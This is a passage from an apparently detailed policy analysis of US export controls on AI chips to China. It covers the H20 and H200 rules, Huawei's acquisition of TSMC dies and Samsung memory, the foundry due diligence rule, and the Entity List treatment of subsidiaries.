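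That view became harder to defend during 2024. According to the Institute for Progress, it was apparent to AI researchers almost a year before the letter that chips like the H20 would be crucial. Others could have seen this when OpenAI released o1, seven months before the letter. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, when sold as a separate component, but exempted memory already packaged with a processor. BIS therefore understood the value of fast memory and could have used that rule to address the H20, but didn't.

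By early 2025, the remaining delay seems to have come from policy decisions. The Institute cites reports that new rules covering the H20 might already have been ready. On 9 April, NPR reported that the Trump administration had backed off a crackdown on the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had notified it of the licence requirement that day.

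Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime. The Institute for Progress estimated that they had about a million H20s, based on reports of how many Nvidia made in 2024. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered another $16 billion worth in early 2025, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. Demand had risen as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models and needed chips to run them.

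The Institute described the new order as more than six times the size of Colossus, the American company xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, then the largest in the world. That comparison counts chips, but Colossus used H100s, which calculate faster than H20s. By TPP, 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, so the order roughly matched Colossus in calculating speed. It had nearly eight times the memory bandwidth, so it would have added much more to China's capacity to run models than to its capacity for traditional training.

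### The supercomputer rule and the April letter

BIS could act quickly by letter because it could name the H20 instead of defining a new class of chip. The letter also needed no White House review or publication. A general rule on memory bandwidth would have needed a limit, a way to measure bandwidth, and a check on which other products it would cover. When BIS finally used memory bandwidth in a rule, in January 2026, it had to specify how to count memory inside and outside the chip's package and how to avoid counting the same connection twice.

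Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth became a control limit in a private letter before it appeared in a published rule. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. AMD, its main American competitor, disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 chip.

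The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send even fairly ordinary chips to China if they know that the buyer will use them in a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress had argued that this rule already covered the $16 billion order, and its case had three steps:

- The rule applies to chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second or transfer at least 150 gigabytes per second. The H20 far exceeds both figures.
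- The buyers were in China, which is in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo.
- BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 million billion operations a second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. By the Institute's count, about 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and with standard racks and aisles they would occupy only about 15,300 cubic feet.

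To stay below the limit, the three companies would have had to spread their chips over nearly 500 clusters. AI companies rarely do this, since large clusters are more efficient. The Institute also pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which the company appeared to have trained on H20s. Training it on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, so Tencent had probably used more. This evidence is weaker, because the instructions Tencent published with the model mention H20s only for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training.

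The count of 2,700 depends on the number format. The Institute used the H20's speed in TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits in memory but calculates with fewer. The H20 is slower in full 32-bit arithmetic, so a supercomputer would need about 4,500 chips. The conclusion still holds, because the buyers would have needed nearly 300 separate clusters.

A bigger difficulty is that this reading would also have covered most earlier sales. By the same method, about 400 H800s are enough to count as a supercomputer, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. If BIS had read its rule this way in 2022, it could have stopped sales of the A800 and H800 without writing new limits. BIS may have read the rule this way but been unable to prove how customers arranged their chips. Exporters need a licence under this rule only if they know, or have reason to know, about the supercomputer. Once BIS has told a company by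 letter that it needs a licence, the company cannot plead ignorance.

If the Institute was right, many H20 sales broke an existing rule rather than exploiting a gap. But the government let Nvidia sell the chip openly for more than a year, so the effect for Chinese buyers was the same as if there had been a gap. The argument also means that BIS could have sent the letter as soon as the H20 went on sale, without any new legal power or rule.

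### Permission to resume

The closure lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The H20 still needed a licence, but the government promised to grant it, so BIS did not have to amend any regulation. Officials can close a gap by letter in a day and can reopen it just as fast without publishing anything.

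In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement the payment.

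After the United States loosened its control on the H20, Chinese policy kept most of the chips out. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, though three buyers had wanted $16 billion worth earlier that year.

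### The H200 rule

After meeting President Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule put this into effect. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and its Federal Register text lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the AMD chip, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

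| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence needed because of the April 2025 letter |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which the government stopped Nvidia from selling to China in August 2022, and has faster memory. The rule also left the original gap open. It used memory bandwidth to decide which chips qualify for easier review, but not which chips need a licence.

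To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. The most important concern supply, users and testing.

- **Supply.** American customers must not face delays because of the exports, and factories must not divert capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of a given chip that the exporter sends to China may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch.
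- **Users.** The chips may not go to military or blacklisted users, who may not have remote access to them either. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and list any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places.
- **Testing.** An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm the specifications of every shipment, though it may test a sample.

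The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America first, where the government collects a 25% import tariff that Trump proclaimed on 14 January. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that the testing requirement may help the government get around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

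The volume cap allows large exports because it depends on all past sales in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them for use in the United States, so the cap would allow 850,000 for China. Including the MI325X raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. If BIS also approved the H100 and other eligible chips, the total could reach 2.3 million. BIS can also change the cap at any time.

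### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales want American companies to keep their revenue and their hold on the Chinese market. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The H20 order alone was worth $16 billion, and under the 2026 arrangement the government takes a share.

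They also argue that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. Developers write much of their code for Nvidia's software, and moving to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to move, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose customers whose money and feedback would help them improve. On this view, a strict control makes Chinese companies switch to domestic chips sooner, which eventually makes the control useless.

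Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence for this argument. To protect domestic chipmakers, Chinese officials have limited imports of a chip their own companies badly want. They evidently believe that American chips would slow the switch to Chinese ones.

But the same behaviour limits what the sales can achieve, because Beijing can admit the chips it needs and turn away the rest. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. China would then get Nvidia chips for the work that its own chips do least well, while Huawei kept a protected market for the rest.

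The revenue argument is also open to question because, as the Institute for Progress pointed out, Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so a sale to China might only displace another sale. This objection is weaker for finished H20s, which Nvidia had designed for China and could not easily sell elsewhere, as its large charge in 2025 shows. It is more persuasive for new H200s, which need factory capacity and memory that Nvidia could use for newer chips.

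### The case against

Critics mainly worry about how much computing power China would gain. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of what the cap allowed, though it acknowledged great uncertainty. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly finds that exports at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. It also calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

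CNAS concedes that the American lead would still grow if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year. But it worries partly that exports would not stay fixed, because chip companies would cite the H200 as a precedent when they ask to export newer chips.

The other main objection is that nobody can enforce the conditions. Once a chip is in China, its owner can move it or rent it to someone else. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen and report their customers, but Chinese law obliges those companies to help the military and security services. CNAS cites research showing that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. IAPS adds that the military has issued dozens of tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. A developer could therefore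 use licensed chips to train a model for civilian use, and the military could later benefit from the model without using the chips itself.

CNAS also doubts that exporters can meet the supply condition. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026. If exporters can honestly certify despite these shortages that sales to China take nothing from American customers, the certificate can't mean much.

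The objections about enforcement seem stronger to me than the supporters' answer to them, which is essentially the list of conditions.

 The conditions do at least give BIS a record of who asked for the chips, and Congress has since published part of it.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

BIS approved exports on nearly the scale that the critics had predicted. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's November 2026 announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If most of these chips were H200s, in six months BIS used up nearly all of the cap that CNAS had estimated.

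BIS can evidently process licences quickly when its leaders want it to. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia H200 exports to China (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, their combined computing speed would match that of the million H20s China had in early 2025. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The list does not itself bar exports, and the January rule uses a separate definition of a military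 user.

Far fewer chips reached mainland China. Chinese customs had reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands, plus small numbers that came through intermediaries.

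Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips would already have passed the American control. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Colette Kress, who had just taken over from Huang as interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that comes to only 70,000 to 100,000 H200s. The Hong Kong figure may be too high, or it may include chips that Nvidia sold through other countries or had not yet counted as sold.

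Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Exports under the January 2026 licensing policy had therefore reached only a small part of what BIS approved, and neither side's predictions about exports at the full cap have been properly tested.

Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to another chip that complies with the limits. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than twice the value of the H20 order that prompted the Institute for Progress to call for a letter.

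## Huawei's access to foreign chip factories and memory makers

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips and sells them in China as an alternative to Nvidia's. To produce them, it needs a factory that can make advanced dies and a supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the dies in the finished chip. The best factories and the three main memory makers are outside China. American officials have tried to cut Huawei off from foreign factories since 2019 and from foreign memory since 2024. At first Huawei relied on legal gaps in the rules. Later it also obtained dies through intermediaries, a violation that called for a different remedy.

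### The Huawei rules of 2019 and 2020

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Exporters then needed a licence to send Huawei anything covered by the EAR, but the EAR did not cover most chips made abroad. A foreign product usually comes under the EAR if American content makes up more than 25% of its value, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. The American machines in a foreign factory do not count towards that share, because they don't become part of the chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips that other companies design, could therefore keep making chips for Huawei. It made the original Ascend 910 until 2020, according to TechPowerUp (2025).

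A year later, BIS closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. A manufacturer abroad now needed a licence to supply Huawei with a chip that met two conditions, which Greenberg Traurig's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei* sets out:

- The factory used American equipment, or foreign equipment that was itself the product of certain American technology.
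- The chip's design came from software or technology that Huawei had provided.

The rule took effect on 15 May 2020, four days before the Federal Register printed it, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items*. Manufacturers that had already started making chips for Huawei had 122 days, until 14 September, to ship them. This let TSMC finish existing work but did not cover new orders.

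The second condition left another gap, because Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, even if TSMC made them on the same machines. On 17 August 2020, BIS dropped the design condition and required a licence for any chip made with the listed American technology if Huawei was the buyer or user. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, BIS described the change as a response to public comments. The same rule added more of Huawei's affiliates to the Entity List and withdrew a temporary licence that had allowed some dealings with the company to continue.

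| From | Chips made abroad to Huawei's designs | Chips made abroad to other companies' designs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | No licence | No licence |
| 15 May 2020 | Licence, except for chips already in production | No licence |
| 17 August 2020 | Licence, except for chips already in production | Licence |
| 14 September 2020 | Licence | Licence |

The gap stayed open for about a year for Huawei's own designs and 15 months for other companies' designs. BIS made the second revision 94 days after the first, but later took 375 days to revise the A800 rule. Comments seem to have helped, as BIS released the fix 34 days after the comment period closed on 14 July.

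Huawei had a year to order chips lawfully and four more months to receive them, but how many it stockpiled is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* says Huawei presumably bought many Ascend 910s before the cut-off, but that old stock is unlikely to explain the more than half a million such processors it reportedly sold in 2024.

### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

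After September 2020, TSMC could not lawfully make AI dies for Huawei without a licence. Huawei's main Chinese alternative was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which has the country's only active production line for 7-nanometre chips, according to Allen. TSMC had used the same generation of technology to make the original Ascend 910. Huawei reportedly still wanted TSMC to make its dies because SMIC had trouble doing so.

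An intermediary could order the dies in its own name and hide who would receive them. TSMC would then make the dies and deliver them unpackaged, and Huawei could have them combined with memory elsewhere.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips that reportedly matched the die. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied acting as an intermediary, according to Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

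In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo and the Singapore company PowerAir. The Edge Singapore reported that PowerAir's listing followed press reports about its possible role in diverting TSMC chips.

Estimates of the number of dies range from two to three million, partly because they count different things. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reported that SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim put Huawei's 2024 purchases at about three million. The Institute for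 Progress says that Huawei bought over two million dies through shell companies, and that TSMC made over three million for AI work by all Chinese firms, only some of them unlawfully.

| Estimate | What it counts | Ascend 910C chips, at two dies each |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million (CSIS) | 910B dies that officials believed Huawei held | 1 million |
| About 3 million (SemiAnalysis and Heim) | 910B dies that Huawei acquired in 2024 | 1.4 to 1.5 million |
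| More than 3 million (Institute for Progress) | Dies made for all Chinese firms' AI work | Not comparable |

The first two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since "more than two million" is a minimum. The Institute for Progress cites reports that a 910C has about 60% of an H100's performance at inference. At that rate, 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs would match 600,000 to 900,000 H100s for running models, if Huawei had enough memory and could package the chips without heavy losses.

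The orders, though large for Huawei, were small for TSMC. A 910B die measures 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a standard silicon wafer. Three million dies would take roughly 38,000 wafers before allowing for defects. That is well under 1% of what TSMC ships in a year, so an order of that size would not stand out by volume alone.

### Why the earlier checks failed

These sales broke the rules. Since August 2020, chips made with American equipment had needed a licence if they were going to Huawei, even if another company ordered them. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress wrote that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion. TSMC might answer that it didn't know who the real customer was, and the rule depends partly on what the manufacturer knows.

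But BIS had also given manufacturers poor guidance on how to spot such a customer. In October 2023, it told them to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

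The 910B die may well have passed this test. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes with 7-nanometre technology, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, the 910B's 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion. A bare die also has no high-bandwidth memory attached, so neither part of the warning would have applied.

Even a careful manufacturer could have trouble checking further. BIS noted that contracts may forbid a manufacturer to analyse a customer's design file, and that the file doesn't always show how fast the chip will be. The gap here was in the manufacturers' checks, not in the prohibition.

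### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, named for the factories that make chips for other companies. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January, a little over three months after the TechInsights discovery, compared with ten months for the A800 fix. BIS said it had decided "over the past year" that the controls needed changing, so it may have started work before October.

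The rule reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a controlled AI chip for data centres. A foundry that wants to export it without a licence has to overcome the presumption, and it can do so in three ways:

1. **A trusted designer.** The designer is on an approved list or meets the criteria for an "authorised" designer, and it attests that the chip falls below the performance limits.
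2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.
3. **Packaging by an approved company.** An outside packager on a second list confirms the transistor count.

BIS chose these measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows which technology it is using, and whoever packages the chip can count the transistors across all its dies. A single die with 44 billion transistors would exceed the limit, and two would bring the total to 88 billion.

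BIS initially approved 24 packagers and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Other designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries qualified as authorised without applying, unless they were located in China or another embargoed country or had an ultimate parent there. They had to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. From 13 April 2026, designers kept this status only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. This lets small companies keep trading while officials vet them.

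Allen compares the rule to a white list, because it relies on a list of trusted companies rather than on identifying every front company. He expected it to make TSMC's advanced capacity almost unreachable for Chinese AI companies, even through complicated networks of shell companies. That seems right for large AI dies, if foundries follow the rule.

### The dispute over enforcement

Within four months of the foundry rule, it was unclear whether foundries still needed a licence to export the chips it presumed to be restricted. The presumption determines a chip's classification, but a separate provision determines where the chip can go without a licence. BIS wrote the foundry rule to work with a worldwide licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced the same month. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

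If a little-known designer in Singapore orders dies from TSMC for delivery to a packager in Malaysia, the worldwide requirement means that TSMC needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption. Without that requirement, TSMC could argue that the shipment needs no licence even if the dies count as AI chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said the announcement had created ambiguity about unpackaged dies going to designers outside China who were not on the approved list, and urged BIS to clarify that the foundry rule "remains in effect". Exports of that kind had supplied Huawei before.

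On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on sales of finished chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the guidance left open a loophole that freed foundries from having to check for Chinese front companies, Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters. TSMC declined to comment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also noted in a policy brief that the guidance did not mention due diligence by chip producers (FDD, 2026).

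In June, senators from both parties asked for stricter rules on foundries, according to GMT Eight's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Strict Controls on TSMC* (2026). A letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a 23 June Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. If that report is correct, officials understood the problem and had a quick remedy but chose not to use it.

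McGuire and Moolenaar disagree more about whether the foundry rule still applied than about the danger. BIS had never withdrawn the rule, which supports Moolenaar's view that it did. But much of the rule's force came from the worldwide licence requirement, and a foundry that thought BIS would not enforce that requirement had little reason to refuse orders. Sales to front companies in this period may therefore have used a lawful gap or broken a rule that officials had left unclear.

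It is also uncertain how many AI dies, if any, passed through. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis suggested in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get other parts from TSMC, namely general-purpose processors and networking chips for data centres. This suggests that the intermediaries were still operating, but not that they were again supplying AI dies.

### The narrower exceptions of November 2026

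BIS changed the exceptions in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, 172 days after McGuire's warning. The two packaging routes no longer apply to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country of concern. The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the routes also no longer apply to designers with such ties to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Designers in either group can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorised. BIS said in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the change gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

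The Korean article describes the scheme that BIS wanted to prevent. A Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, divides an AI chip into dies that each fall below the transistor limit, and has a Korean or Taiwanese factory make them. The old packaging routes should have caught the scheme if the packager counted all the dies in the finished product, but they offered less protection if the dies left the packager as separate products and someone combined them later.

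The same rule ended the uncertainty over destinations. It formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, but it added one for the five countries and restored the earlier requirements for countries of concern, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS also kept its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips, whatever their destination.

Some of the burden of the new restrictions will fall on honest companies. Small designers without approved status used the packaging routes most, and six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owner now needs BIS's approval or a licence before TSMC or Samsung can ship its chip. A front company in a country outside the restrictions can still use the packaging routes if it hides its ownership, though the transistor limit still applies to its orders.

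### Memory bought before the control

Huawei also needed foreign memory, and officials gave it time to stock up. The chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 did not restrict high-bandwidth memory for China as a whole. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for this memory, and Huawei bought mainly from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, nearly 26 months after the first chip controls, BIS announced a licence requirement for exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, with a presumption of denial.

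BIS set the limit by a measure called memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The area used is that of the package or the stack of memory dies. According to CSIS, the strictest controls begin above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so a stack of 100 square millimetres could read or write up to 330 gigabytes per second before they applied. This allows sales of HBM2, a type of memory introduced in 2016, but only directly to the final user and not for AI. Sales of every later generation are blocked. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American equipment, and it covers companies headquartered in China wherever they buy.

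Huawei had advance warning of the control. The Institute for Progress says the plans leaked nearly six months before it and that Huawei stored a year's supply in advance. Allen told a House subcommittee that officials had "telegraphed" the restrictions in July 2024, which would mean four to five months' warning, and that Huawei had built a multi-year stockpile. He blamed a recurring compromise between officials who want a surprise attack and officials who want no attack, which produces an "attack without the surprise", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025).

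A simple calculation shows how a known drafting period can add more to the delay than its own length. Assume that a buyer has no stock when it learns of the plan, and then buys at a steady rate until the control takes effect. The time from the leak until the buyer runs out is:

Delay = notice period × (rate of purchase ÷ rate of use)

If the buyer doesn't know a control is planned, it buys only what it uses, and a six-month drafting period delays the shortage by six months. If it learns of the plan on the first day and triples its purchases, it buys 18 months' supply, uses six months' worth, and has a year's supply left when the control begins, so the shortage comes 18 months after it learned of the plan. The Institute for Progress's figures of six months' notice and a year's supply fit this example.

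Stockpiling has limits, because a buyer can't triple its orders if suppliers have sold out, and it has to pay for memory that may become outdated. Keeping planned controls secret doesn't prevent all stockpiling. Allen's industry sources told him that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought more American chipmaking tools than they needed because they expected future controls. They could buy the tools lawfully by saying that they would make only less advanced chips. SMIC later acquired some of the unused tools for its 7-nanometre factory, although moving them there legally would have required a new licence. A faster rule would have stopped the original purchases, which could have been lawful, and better enforcement would have stopped any unlicensed transfer.

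For memory, the delay after the announcement may have mattered even more than the leak. Companies did not have to comply until 31 December, 29 days after BIS announced the control. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million memory stacks, seven million of them in those 29 days. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis estimates China's total stockpile at 13 million.

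These figures rely on proprietary data and cover China as a whole, so Huawei's own share may be smaller. Samsung could probably have delivered seven million stacks in a month only if it already had most of them ready. Still, the total closely matches the supply of TSMC dies. The original Ascend 910 used four stacks with one computing die. If the 910B die also needs four, 2.9 million dies would take 11.6 million stacks. At that rate, the December shipments alone would be enough for about 875,000 finished 910C chips.

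The grace period in the 2020 Huawei rule was better designed because it covered only chips already in production. A similar condition in December 2024 could have let Samsung finish its existing orders without selling its inventory. BIS had warned in 2023 that delayed controls allow stockpiling.

Officials had a reason to talk to other governments first. Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said she had to make sure China could not buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. That is a good reason to consult about chipmaking tools that companies can build without American parts. It is weaker for memory, because every major supplier was either American or dependent on American equipment, so BIS could control their sales without waiting for South Korea to agree.

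Much of this memory reached China through a gap in the rules, because companies could sell it to most Chinese buyers without a licence until the deadline. Sales to Huawei are harder to classify. Because Samsung uses American equipment, the August 2020 rule appears to have already required a licence for memory that Samsung knew was going to Huawei. But sales through other Chinese companies could hide the destination, as they had with the dies. A countrywide control is easier to enforce because the supplier only needs to know that the buyer is Chinese.

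The stockpiles delayed the effect of both closures. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei's TSMC dies would run out within nine months, which would be up to 20 months after TSMC stopped the shipments. SMIC was expanding its production of replacement dies, which left memory as the main constraint. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its memory controls, but did not ask it to relax those on TSMC or on the most advanced chipmaking machines.

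## Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS had to add Huawei's affiliates to the Entity List by name because listing a company did not restrict its subsidiaries. A subsidiary that BIS had not named could usually buy American goods without the licence its parent needed. BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricted any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule 42 days later under a trade deal with China.

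| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2023 | BIS lists the Chinese server maker Inspur Group |
| 7 March 2023 | The Commerce Department says it is reviewing the entry |
| 25 March 2025 | BIS lists six Inspur subsidiaries |
| 29 September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule takes effect |
| 30 October 2025 | The Treasury Secretary announces its suspension |
| 10 November 2025 | The suspension begins |
| 5 November 2026 | BIS files a two-month extension |
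| 10 January 2027 | The suspension is due to end |

### Why listing a parent left out its subsidiaries

Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS used what it called a "legally distinct" standard (Federal Register 2025). A listing covered a company's branches in the same country, because a branch is legally part of the company. It did not cover a subsidiary, even if wholly owned, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was not covered either, unless BIS had listed it separately. An exporter still broke the rules if it sold to a subsidiary or foreign office knowing that the goods were meant for the listed company.

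The Treasury has long treated subsidiaries differently. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people and companies that American businesses may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. If those on the list together own 50% or more of another company, the sanctions generally cover that company too, even if it isn't listed.

The two lists treat subsidiaries differently partly because they have different purposes. The Treasury's sanctions are about property, and a company that a sanctioned person half owns is largely that person's property. The Entity List is about conduct, and a committee of officials from several departments adds an organisation when "specific and articulable facts" link it to activities that threaten American interests. A parent's work for the military does not prove that every subsidiary is involved. The old standard also made compliance simple,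 because exporters only had to check a name against a list.

A company can create a subsidiary much faster than officials can investigate and list one. BIS acknowledged that it had often had to issue further rules to list affiliates, and that listed companies could respond by creating more.

### Inspur's two years

Inspur was the world's third-largest server supplier when BIS listed the parent company in March 2023 for allegedly acquiring American goods to support China's military. The listing did not name Inspur Electronic Information Industry, a subsidiary at the same corporate address. The subsidiary, which trades on the Chinese stock market, had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021, according to Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur*.

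Officials knew about the problem within five days. On 7 March, a Commerce Department spokesperson said the department was reviewing Inspur's entry and would "update it as appropriate". The spokesperson also called shipments to related companies a "red flag", because the goods might end up with the listed parent. An export lawyer who works with chip companies said many of his clients had paused shipments to Inspur's subsidiaries. Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company would "probably be working with other partners".

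BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, on 25 March 2025, 754 days after it listed their parent. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it said they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, partly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for government and military projects.

In between, the subsidiaries could lawfully buy much the same goods as any other Chinese company. They needed a licence for an A100 or H100, but could buy A800s and H800s until October 2023 and H20s from early 2024. They could also buy the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts that every server needs. These purchases were lawful only if the seller had no reason to know that the goods were going to the parent, a supercomputer or the military. Given what BIS later said about the subsidiaries, some of these purchases may have been unlawful.

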